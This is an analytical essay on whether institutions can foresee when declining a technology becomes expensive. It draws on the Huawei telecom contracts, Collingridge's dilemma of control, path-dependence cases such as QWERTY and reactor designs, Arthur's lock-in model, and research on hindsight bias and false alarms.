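# Can institutions tell in advance when a cheap chance to decline a technology is closing?

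## What does it mean for a cheap chance to decline a technology to close?

Declining a technology means deciding not to develop, deploy or buy it, either for good or until some stated condition is met. A parliament can do this by passing a ban, a firm by choosing another supplier, and a scientific community by agreeing not to run a certain kind of experiment. How much they lose by declining depends heavily on when they do it. Before anyone has built factories, signed contracts or organized their work around a technology, those who decline it lose little beyond the good it would have done. Later, they also have to remove equipment, pay compensation and find a substitute. The *window* is the period when declining is still cheap compared with what it will cost later. Its *closing* is the rise in cost that ends it, which can take anywhere from an afternoon to forty years.

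In 2003 BT, the company responsible for large parts of Britain's telecommunications network, started a £10 billion upgrade and told government officials that Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, was interested in supplying part of it. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005, and the equipment went into the network from January 2007. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), an inquiry by the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, found that officials did not raise the security question with any minister until 2006. Whether the equipment was dangerous remained in dispute. Huawei denied any direct link with the Chinese government or military. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was confident that the network had not been at risk, but thought it impossible to check more than a million lines of code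 and be sure of finding everything. It was much clearer that refusing the equipment would become harder once BT signed the contract.

A chance to decline a technology is "cheap" only in comparison with declining it later. Officials first told the Committee that they had no means of blocking the deal. The Cabinet Office later acknowledged that the powers existed, and that officials had known this but judged the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using them too serious. The government would have had to compensate BT for any losses. Refusal would therefore already have had consequences in 2004, and calling the chance cheap at that point means only that those consequences were growing.

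*Exit cost* is what it costs to withdraw from a technology after adopting it. A later and different generation of Huawei equipment gives some idea of the size. In July 2020, the UK government's press release *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* announced a ban on buying the company's 5G equipment after that December and a 2027 deadline for removing what operators had already installed. The stated reason was that new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply had left British experts unable to vouch for its future products, and nobody announced finding a back door. The minister responsible, Dowden (2020), estimated in *2020 Statement on Huawei* that this and the milder limits adopted that January would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. He warned that removing the equipment faster risked disrupting mobile networks.

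Dowden wanted a consultation first for full-fibre broadband, because only one other supplier was large enough. This is an example of *entrenchment*, in which equipment, habits, interests or rivals' actions make a technology hard to give up. The strongest form is lock-in, where adopters no longer switch on their own.

People disagree about exit costs even after a technology has been installed. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times*, reported an estimate of up to US$46 billion for removing Chinese equipment from networks across the European Union, about three times what the European Commission had suggested. The estimate came from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body. According to Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors*, seven network operators had commissioned it. They would be paying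 for the removal, so they had good reason to want a high estimate. Still, if estimates differ threefold when the equipment is already in place, we shouldn't expect precision from one made ten years earlier.

### The dilemma of control

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gives the standard account of why control comes too late. Collingridge wrote that controlling a technology is difficult because in its early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences to warrant controlling" it. Once people can see the harm, he added, controlling the technology takes a long time and a lot of money.

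*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) lays this out as a dilemma. People who try to control a technology by foreseeing its effects fail because their forecasts are unreliable, and those who wait for the effects to appear fail because the technology has by then become rigid. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 its design or use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Now that everyone can see these effects, change is very hard.

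People at the time did worry about cars. The UK Parliament's *Damage to crops by dust from motor* (1906) records a complaint from the rural district council in Barnstaple, Devon, that clouds of dust from motor vehicles were spoiling crops and making the highways dangerous to other traffic. The minister referred it to a Royal Commission on Motor Cars. The complaint was sensible and the government had a body in place to consider it, but the complaint was about dust and gave no warning of smog.

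### Knowing the harm and knowing the closing

An institution facing a new technology might know that the technology does harm, that refusing it will become harder, and roughly when that will happen. It can know any one of these without the others, but people often confuse them, usually by treating a warning about harm as if it were also a warning that the chance to refuse is closing.

Collingridge's dilemma is mainly about harm. Collingridge argues that, early on, people cannot know enough about a technology's consequences. He assumes that stopping it costs more later, but does not say when the cost rises. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, break the dilemma into assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The dilemma therefore leaves open whether somebody could foresee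 when a technology will become expensive to stop, even if nobody can foresee what it will do to people.

There is some reason to expect exit cost to be easier to predict than harm. Harm depends on how millions of people will use a technology, and often on chemistry or biology that no one has studied yet. Much of exit cost depends on more ordinary facts, such as when a contract is due for signature, how many plants are under construction and how many other suppliers are left. BT knew its own procurement plans, but knowledge of the possible harm came separately. The Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the Intelligence and Security Committee in early 2008 that the Chinese state might in theory exploit weaknesses in the equipment, when the contract was three years old and the equipment was already in use.

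The motor car is an awkward case for this hopeful view. Nobody signed a contract for it. It became hard to give up because of roads, suburbs, refineries and where people chose to work, and in 1908 these were about as hard to foresee as the smog. Some think AI is more like the car than the BT contract. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds no clear points of no return and says that people may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. So the answer probably differs from one technology to another, and only past cases can show how often anyone knew the chance to decline was closing while the harm was still uncertain.

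Knowing when the chance to decline a technology will close is useful if people at least suspect the technology is harmful, because they then know how long they have to investigate. The closing is not in itself a reason to decline. Every large purchase becomes harder to back out of after some date, and a government that declined everything with such a date would never make a large purchase.

### Collingridge's remedy

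*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable. But he did not see better forecasting as the way out. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by the discovery of errors, Collingridge took mistakes to be unavoidable. Someone deciding about a young technology decides in ignorance, unable to list all the outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them.

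A person in that position can prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which Collingridge calls *corrigible*. A decision is corrigible if people can find out quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) give the related term "control cost", the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Exit cost is the control cost when the remedy is to withdraw. If nobody can tell in advance what the control cost will be, Collingridge advises taking the option with low fixed costs, since less money is then sunk if the decision is a mistake.

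Collingridge would ask how hard it would be to stop running a power station, whereas a forecaster of harm has to say what the station will do to the surrounding country over forty years. He would prefer many small generating units to a few very large ones, because a utility can close a small unit easily. In the electricity industry, forecasting added to the problem. Planners made generous forecasts of demand as a precaution and built large stations to meet them. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose, and the forecasts came true. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle", and each turn of it made building more large stations look like the cautious choice.

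Flexibility costs money, mostly in lost economies of scale, and Croy's objection starts from this cost. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, then nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring or correcting it either, so the advice to take the most corrigible path is useless just when Collingridge most wants people to follow it. How much flexibility is worth buying depends on how likely the mistakes are and how bad they would be. Suppose a rigid system would cost £100 million to abandon and a flexible one £20 million, but the flexible one costs £10 million more to build. The flexible system is worth the extra money only if the chance of having to abandon the system is above one in eight, and estimating that chance requires a prediction, which Collingridge has ruled out.

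Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. This seems about half right. An engineer can see from the plans that a large dam will be harder to undo than a small pump, and Collingridge listed a few such features, including long construction times. But the plans do not show what other people will later build around the dam. Croy's objection therefore stands, though meeting it takes less foresight than it first appears. To decide how much flexibility to aim for, people need a rough estimate of the chance that *something* will go wrong, and they can make one without any idea what it will be. Croy concludes only that predictions get better by degrees (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908) and that developers should make sure some of the options they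 pursue are corrigible.

### Is the dilemma an argument for acting early?

Opponents of precautionary regulation object instead to how people use the dilemma. They argue that if people believe control is easy only at the start, they will want governments to intervene then, which can easily lead to forbidding new products until their developers prove them harmless. These critics regard "anticipatory governance" and "upstream governance" as politer names for the same policy. They add that its supporters rarely say in detail what governments should do, and that societies have generally adapted to new technologies by muddling through.

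*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a proposed measure of how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, moves directly from Collingridge's dilemma to the conclusion that the time to build governance is now, before there is proof of AI consciousness. The complaint applies only in part, since the paper calls for capacity to govern and not for a ban. But the inference is too quick, because it drops the half of the dilemma that says early control lacks justification. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, keeps both halves, arguing that early action is easy but uncertain, while delay brings clarity but makes action harder.

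The critics have a weaker case against Collingridge than against the people who cite him, because very little of what he recommends resembles a demand for proof of safety. Genus and Stirling reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a movement to bring public values into research policy, and found that its writers constantly invoke the dilemma but engage with little else in Collingridge's work. These writers leave out most of his positive advice, which was to keep several options open, break the hedging circle, distrust very large units, and expect experts to defend the technology they have built their careers on. They also leave out his observation that competition between firms or countries can narrow the options, because everyone races to improve the same design and nobody explores another. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge wanted people to judge a technology by qualities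 they can inspect now, such as flexibility and reversibility, instead of by its predicted outcomes.

Collingridge borrowed heavily from Charles Lindblom, the political scientist who wrote "The science of muddling through". Collingridge and his critics both favour trial and error, but they disagree about whether it remains possible once a technology is entrenched. The critics assume that society can keep adjusting, but Collingridge thought that scale, competition and dogmatic experts could prevent this. He concluded that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

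That last rule is demanding, and its critics have a point. Liebert and Schmidt warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between the rule and problems like climate change, which seem to call for large, fast changes.

### Whose knowledge counts

Legislatures, government agencies, scientific communities, firms, and groups of states acting together can all decline a technology, and each of these institutions consists of many people. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that Collingridge's dilemma identifies a problem of timing but doesn't explain the failures of knowledge that produce it. It also argues that the knowledge people need to act may be scattered so widely that no one person has it. Anyone who claims that an institution foresaw that its chance to decline a technology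 was closing therefore has to say which people foresaw it and whether they could do anything about it.

The BT contract shows how badly this can go. Officials in the trade department and the Cabinet Office decided against blocking it. The technical advice came from a body that answered to the Foreign Secretary. The Home Secretary was the first minister to hear of the security issue. The power to intervene apparently belonged to the Culture Secretary, whose department took no part, as far as the Intelligence and Security Committee could discover. The Trade Secretary, Patricia Hewitt, discussed the contract with BT as a question of competition, but officials did not take the opportunity to mention security.

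## How does refusing a technology become expensive?

Refusing Huawei's equipment became more expensive after 2005 because BT had signed a contract and then started installing what it had bought. Officials could have learned both dates from BT. But refusing a technology also becomes more expensive for reasons that don't appear in any company's plans. Other people build things that depend on it, some come to earn their living from it, competing products disappear, and rivals learn how to make it. Whether an institution can tell in advance that the chance to refuse is closing depends on which of these is happening.

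### Sunk capital and complementary assets

Sunk capital is money that an owner has spent on equipment and cannot get back. Suppose an old machine costs £6 million a year to run, while a better one would cost £4 million a year to run and another £3 million a year to pay for. The owner keeps the old machine, because replacing it would raise the yearly cost to £7 million and scrapping it would not return its purchase price. This is the simplest case of *path dependence*, in which a present outcome depends on the order of earlier events. The economic historian Douglas Puffert considers it trivial because it ends when the equipment wears out. The owner then has to buy something new anyway, so refusing the old technology is cheap again for a while. An institution that has missed one such chance can usually work out when the next will come.

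Railways rarely get a second chance to choose their gauge. The engineer George Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that gauge on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have mostly favoured a broader one. None of the original equipment is still in service, so sunk capital cannot explain why the gauge survives. Puffert argues that it survives because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in use.

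Wheels are a *complementary asset* to track, meaning something bought or built that works only, or best, with a particular technology. A railway company buys both, but complementary assets often belong to other people, as with the cars that needed leaded fuel. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) argues that pioneers usually fail to foresee these investments. Neither group behind the Betamax and VHS video formats expected pre-recorded films and rental shops to matter commercially.

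This weakens the hope that exit cost is easier to predict than harm. Although contract dates are easy to predict, exit cost also depends on what outsiders will build around a product, which is hard to foresee. They build in public, though. Nobody in the video business foresaw the rental shops, but anyone could have counted them once they began to open.

### Increasing returns to adoption

Many technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) lists four causes identified by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Makers spread large set-up costs over more units, so each unit gets cheaper. Users learn to get more out of the product, and their experience leads to improvements. People gain from choosing what others have chosen,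 because a popular computer has more software and a popular car has more repair shops. People also adopt a technology because they expect it to become widely used, which increases its use.

Some technologies instead become more expensive as they spread. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which costs more as builders use up the good dam sites. Other people's adoption of such a technology does not by itself make refusing it late more expensive than refusing it early.

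### Organised beneficiaries

Pierson thinks it is harder to reverse course in politics than in a market. A worker with a bad employer can leave, and an investor can back a better product. But laws bind even those who dislike them, and repealing one takes many people acting together, each of whom hesitates to spend effort on a campaign the others may not join. People who do well under the existing arrangement may also gain enough authority to change the rules in their favour, which can turn a small advantage into a large one. Finally, most political institutions make it easier to leave things alone than to change them.

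Politicians' short time horizons add to this. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American state pension. Stockman replied that he didn't want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". A minister who declines a technology early is in a similar position, because the current government takes on a burden that benefits a later one.

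Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population as evidence that organised groups last. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that size for at least five decades and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. The count includes only groups that became very large, so it cannot show how many small ones failed. It does suggest that a lobby is much easier to oppose before it has grown. When a technology is new, the firms and workers who would fight a ban may not exist yet. By the same argument, an early ban would also last, because it would create its own beneficiaries.

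### Lost alternatives and spreading knowledge

Refusing a technology usually means using an alternative, which may no longer be for sale. Dowden faced a similar difficulty with full-fibre broadband. Arthur's example is the steam car. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were briefly better than contemporary steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never received the same development. A 1970 NASA study concluded that engineers could design a steam system about as heavy as an ordinary car's, with fuel costs no higher.

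Yet in 1904, by Arthur's account, dozens of models of steam car still existed. If he has dated the decisive advantage correctly, the choice had mostly closed six years earlier, but someone counting the models on sale would have thought it was still wide open. The number of alternatives is easy to observe, but here it changed too late to serve as a warning.

Nobody can reverse the spread of knowledge. Pierson notes that many kinds of knowledge are *nonrival*, meaning one firm's use of an idea does not stop another firm from using it. A country can close its own plants, but it cannot take back what foreign engineers have learned from them. If those engineers work for a competitor or an enemy, declining the technology also means going without something the other side has. That disadvantage can grow even for a country that has never bought or built anything, and rivals may hide how far they have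 got.

### Arthur's two technologies

Arthur presented a model of increasing returns, simple enough to work by hand, in the 1983 paper and again in the widely cited version he published in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, as their old equipment breaks down, and each has to choose A or B and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

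Each adopter compares what the two technologies are worth on the day. For someone who naturally prefers B, technology A is worth *a* plus *s* for every earlier adopter of A, while B is worth *b* plus *s* for every earlier adopter of B. Here *b* is larger than *a*, and *b* − *a* measures how strong the initial preference is. If A gets far enough ahead, the extra gain from its larger following outweighs the preference. This happens when

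lead of A over B > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

Once technology A gets far enough ahead of technology B, everyone chooses A, including people who would have preferred B at the start, and each new adopter widens the lead. If B gets far enough ahead instead, everyone chooses B.

If *b* − *a* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, with the same figures for both kinds of adopter, the second kind abandons its favourite when the lead reaches 10/0.5 = 20. (At exactly 20 the two technologies are worth the same to it, and for simplicity I count that as lock-in.) Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement, treats the two lock-in points as absorbing barriers, which the process cannot leave once it reaches them.

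The standard results for such a gambler apply here. From a level start, reaching either barrier takes 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions on average. If A leads by *x*, its chance of winning is (*x* + 20)/40, and lock-in takes another 400 − *x*² adoptions on average.

| Lead | Chance that the leader wins | Average adoptions left before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 375 |
| 10 | 75% | 300 |
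| 15 | 87.5% | 175 |
| 19 | 97.5% | 39 |

When neither technology starts with a lead, someone who knows every number in the model except the order in which buyers arrive cannot predict which technology will win. But they can be sure that one will, and they can use sales figures to measure how close the market is to lock-in.

They cannot predict when lock-in will happen, however. The average wait is 400 adoptions, but the standard deviation is about 326, and lock-in would come after only 20 if every adopter chose the same technology. The measurement also depends heavily on *s*, which real observers have to estimate. If the true value were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the barrier would be at 40 and the average wait would be 1,600 adoptions. Arthur also found that the two technologies may share the market indefinitely if the gains from further adoption tail off, as they do when users have learned most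 of what there is to learn.

The model also gives a price for reversing course. To keep people who naturally prefer B choosing it after A has locked in, a government must pay each of them 0.5 for every unit of A's lead beyond 20, which comes to 10 at a lead of 40 and 50 at a lead of 120. The cost climbs steadily, with no jump at the barrier, but past that point the market can no longer drift back without help. Arthur describes policy at this stage as balanced on a razor's edge, because small subsidies achieve nothing while a large enough one could drive out A instead.

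Arthur's model assumes that adopters must choose either A or B, so it fits a government choosing between network suppliers better than one deciding whether to have the technology at all. It can cover the second case if B is the old way of doing things and the old way also gets worse as people leave it, as a bus service does when its passengers buy cars.

### Narrow windows

With increasing returns, early events matter more than later ones. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw raises one colour's share from a half to two-thirds, but once the urn holds a thousand balls, a draw changes the shares by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

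A public body that wants to influence the outcome therefore has most power at the start, when it knows least about the technologies. This early period is short and tends to end before the evidence arrives. Puffert reports that David had already argued in 1987 that lock-in may come before anyone knows how beneficial the different paths would be. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the missing knowledge concerns the merits of the competing technologies as well as their harms.

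David advises governments to keep the options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and to use the time to learn more, rather than pick winners early. In the meantime, people go without a useful product. David would weigh that loss against the expected value of the new information, so somebody has to judge how quickly that information is likely to arrive.

Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, added a policymaker to Arthur's model to see when intervention works best. One of the two technologies suits more people, but the policymaker does not know which. A policymaker who cares only about users in the distant future and can intervene only once should wait until the lead reaches the barrier, then direct enough adoptions to the lagging technology to halve the lead. With the numbers above, that means waiting for a lead of 20 and then directing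 ten adoptions to the lagging technology. A policymaker who cares only about present users should back a clear leader at once. In cases between these two, it may be best not to intervene.

The patient policymaker can wait because it knows exactly where the barrier is and can act as soon as the lead reaches it. Real governments lack both that knowledge and that speed. In the worked example, the lead can go from 10 to 20 in as few as ten adoptions, so a government that needed longer than that to pass a law would have to start earlier, when it knows less.

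The best-known empirical case is nuclear power. By the late 1950s there were about a dozen possible reactor designs. The main contenders used light water (ordinary water), heavy water, or gas and graphite. According to Cabral and Kretschmer, nobody saw any of them as clearly superior, yet experts predicted that learning and network effects would eventually make one of them dominant. If so, the experts, much like Arthur's observer, could see that lock-in was coming but not which design would win.

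The US Navy chose light water reactors for its submarines. By the time a market for civilian power stations appeared, light water had such a large head start that other designs could not catch up. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes its dominance largely to this early adoption and development, and notes that people consider light water inferior to other designs. The inferiority is harder to establish than the head start, because the other designs never received comparable development, and a comparison has to set a mature reactor against what engineers expected the others to become. The head start came from the Navy, a public body that greatly influenced the outcome while buying engines for submarines.

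### Was it a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history can shape a market's outcome, but they think it very rarely leads to a mistake that people could have recognized and avoided at the time. They sort path dependence into three degrees. In the first, history decides the outcome but no efficiency is lost, as when a country settles on driving on the left. In the second, people regret the outcome, but nobody could have known better at the time, or avoiding it would not have been worthwhile. In the third, the only one that counts as an avoidable mistake, people could have known at the time that a better outcome was available and worth the effort of reaching.

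Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an avoidable mistake is also a business opportunity. Arthur had described a case in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. If each newcomer picks whichever is worth more at the time, everyone picks A, although after 90 adoptions A is worth only 19 and B would have been worth 31. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the owner of B could sell below cost at first and raise the price later. With Arthur's numbers, the first 20 users would need about 63 in total subsidies, after which B would attract people without them. Once B had 90 users, each newcomer would be 21 better off with B than with A, which would still have no users, so the owner could recover the money from a handful of customers.

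The remedy works if somebody owns B and can foresee what it will be worth. Puffert notes that foresight was usually poor in the cases economists argue about. Pierson adds that nobody can patent a political institution or raise venture capital to build one, so even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about products, they have shown little about laws and lobbies.

David attacks the third degree itself. He takes it to mean that people remain in a bad situation although all of them would gain by leaving, even after paying every cost of the move, and he asks why rational people would stay. He uses "lock-in" to mean only that a system will not leave its present state, good or bad, without a push from outside. He also objects to calling an outcome efficient because escaping it is costly, since people might have avoided that cost by choosing differently at the start. *At last, a remedy for chronic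 QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) defends his example of software that could not handle the year 2000, with repairs that he expected to cost $300 billion.

This last objection seems right. A government may be rational to keep a system that is too expensive to remove, and may still have been wrong to allow it in the first place. But to show that it was wrong, critics have to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test by naming something that people could have known and done at the time.

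The two sides have argued longest about the typewriter. Christopher Sholes arrived at the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 while trying to stop his machine's type bars from jamming, and Remington made about a thousand machines with it. In David's account, QWERTY won because typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch-typing on it. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which led new typists to learn the same keyboard. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which its supporters thought much faster, never came into wide use.

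Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard. Arthur had repeated a report that it was 35% faster, but they found the experiments behind David's claims dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2% to 6% at most. They concluded that retraining typists could never pay. Another sceptic, Deirdre McCloskey, asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch. David called that test circular because it checks for a mistake using the choices of people who already live with its results.

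Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence on the size of the loss, and QWERTY is a poor example of a costly error. But firms' failure to retrain their typists does not settle how the keyboard won. Firms would behave the same way whether QWERTY had been good enough all along or a better keyboard had lost its chance in the nineteenth century. Puffert thinks the answer depends on who taught people to type in those early years. David showed that independent schools and manuals taught QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that makers of other keyboards could have offered lessons with their machines, but gave no evidence that any did.

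## How can we judge afterwards whether a closing was visible beforehand?

To apply Liebowitz and Margolis's test of whether people could have known better at the time, a critic has to work out what somebody knew on a particular date. The critic nearly always knows how things turned out, as Arthur knew that petrol had beaten steam when he looked for the years in which petrol pulled ahead. The surviving records are also skewed towards disasters, because refusals and mistaken warnings leave fewer traces.

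### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome in experiments published in 1975 and later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Israeli university students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only this description. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everyone then used the description to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

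Students who had read no outcome gave the British an average 33.8% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. A false outcome also raised estimates. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% in the group that had read no outcome. Fischhoff ran the exercise six times, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which produced 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

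The students also rated how relevant each fact in the description was on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one run, students given no outcome rated it 4.28, those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. This is more worrying than the shift in probabilities for anyone searching an archive for signals, because a sentence in an old memorandum can look like a plain warning only because the reader knows which sentence turned out to matter. Fischhoff recalled in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced the work. Wohlstetter described how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been lost in noise.

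Trying to set the outcome aside doesn't help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, which is close to what a historian does, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memories of what they predicted. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. A retired official may likewise be sincere but wrong in remembering that they saw a closing in advance.

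FORRT's replication atlas, an online record of attempts to repeat published studies, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 work. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) failed to reproduce the effect and concluded that the original has low replicability. Fischhoff's exact figures should therefore be treated with some caution.

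The bias also appears in other kinds of experiment, though. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports that people misremember their earlier judgments as closer to the truth than they were, even when they have learned only about *other* objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved, so the bias may come with real learning. If this carries over to history, someone who has read a great deal about one technological disaster may overrate what people could have foreseen in another.

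A shift of ten percentage points would not make an unforeseeable closing look obvious. But the shift in the Gurkha case was more than 20 points, enough to raise a one-in-three chance to better than even, and many arguments about foresight depend on differences of that size.

### Technologies nobody built

*Paths Untaken*, Matthijs Maas's 2022 essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, collects cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early attempt at something like the internet. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

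Maas thinks the list is probably too short because refusals are easy to miss. People remember new weapons, but rejected proposals tend to be recorded only in footnotes, or not at all. Those who do come across one may assume that the idea would never have worked and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it.

The catalogue is a good reason to distrust the claim that nobody ever turns down a powerful technology. It doesn't show how often people do, because nobody has a list of all the technologies that people might have built. It also mixes very different cases. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them, rather than because of foresight. Maas acknowledges that the motives, which included cost and institutional infighting as well as fear of the risks, are hard to establish.

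Refusals also make closings harder to study. If an adviser warns that a programme will be impossible to stop after next year, and the government stops it at once, nobody will learn whether the adviser was right. A historian can at most look for another country or firm that went ahead, and see whether stopping became harder there in the way the adviser described.

### Warnings nobody remembers

Mistaken warnings disappear for a different reason. If someone says that a technology will soon be unstoppable and it then fades away, no one has much reason to look up the prediction. Correct predictions get into the histories, so foresight looks more common than it was.

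The European Environment Agency's well-known *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 cases in which warnings came true about something that governments and others had once regarded as harmless. One case is asbestos, and the introduction quotes Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who described the "sharp glass-like jagged nature" of asbestos particles and their injurious effects in 1898, a hundred years before the British government decided to ban white asbestos. The editors asked each author to date the first credible scientific warning of harm, and an author who works backwards from a known disaster will usually find one.

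The editors wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times" and not on hindsight, but Fischhoff's second and third experiments suggest that telling people to set hindsight aside achieves little. Most of the authors had also worked on the hazard they wrote about. The asbestos author, for instance, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

The European Environment Agency's collection of cases is better evidence that warnings often existed without reaching the people who could act on them. *Twelve late lessons* calls this "institutional ignorance". In Britain, the agriculture ministry waited some 17 months after it was first alerted to BSE, or mad cow disease, before telling the health department. The editors note that technologies tend to lock in early, but none of their four questions to authors covered when that happened. They also concede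 that nobody could have foreseen some of the costly consequences in the cases.

For the 2001 volume, the editors also looked for opposite cases, in which governments had taken precautions against a danger that did not exist. They invited industry representatives to suggest some but found none suitable. A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), covered such cases in a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The chapter builds on a paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

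Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from four publications, and compared each with the scientific reviews. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent. Four cases met this test. The totals for each verdict are as follows.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
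| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| Someone raised an alarm but nobody regulated | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk meant accepting another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four were American warning labels on saccharin, a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, a mass vaccination against swine flu, and extra corn planted to guard against a blight that came back much weaker than expected. Only saccharin and irradiation involved holding back a product.

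Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, which is more than their count of four out of 88 can support. The 88 were cases that somebody had complained about, not a sample of all warnings, so the count doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating claimed statistical associations as known causes.

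The definition also leaves out alarms that regulators ignored, such as the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the MMR vaccine and autism. That makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but someone deciding how far to trust warnings has to count the mistaken ones whether or not a government acted on them. If all the undecided cases and all the ignored alarms proved groundless, the number of mistaken warnings would rise from 4 to 47.

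All 88 cases concern harm, so we cannot use them to estimate how often people wrongly warn that a chance to refuse is closing. The swine flu case comes closest to helping with this, because officials also had to judge how much time they had. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain resembling the influenza of 1918, and one died. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal. By some accounts, a few colleagues discussed this during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in the 1957 epidemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

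The government vaccinated 40 million people, then suspended the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came. The officials were wrong about the danger, but they may well have been right about how long distribution would take, and recording the episode only as a false alarm leaves that out.

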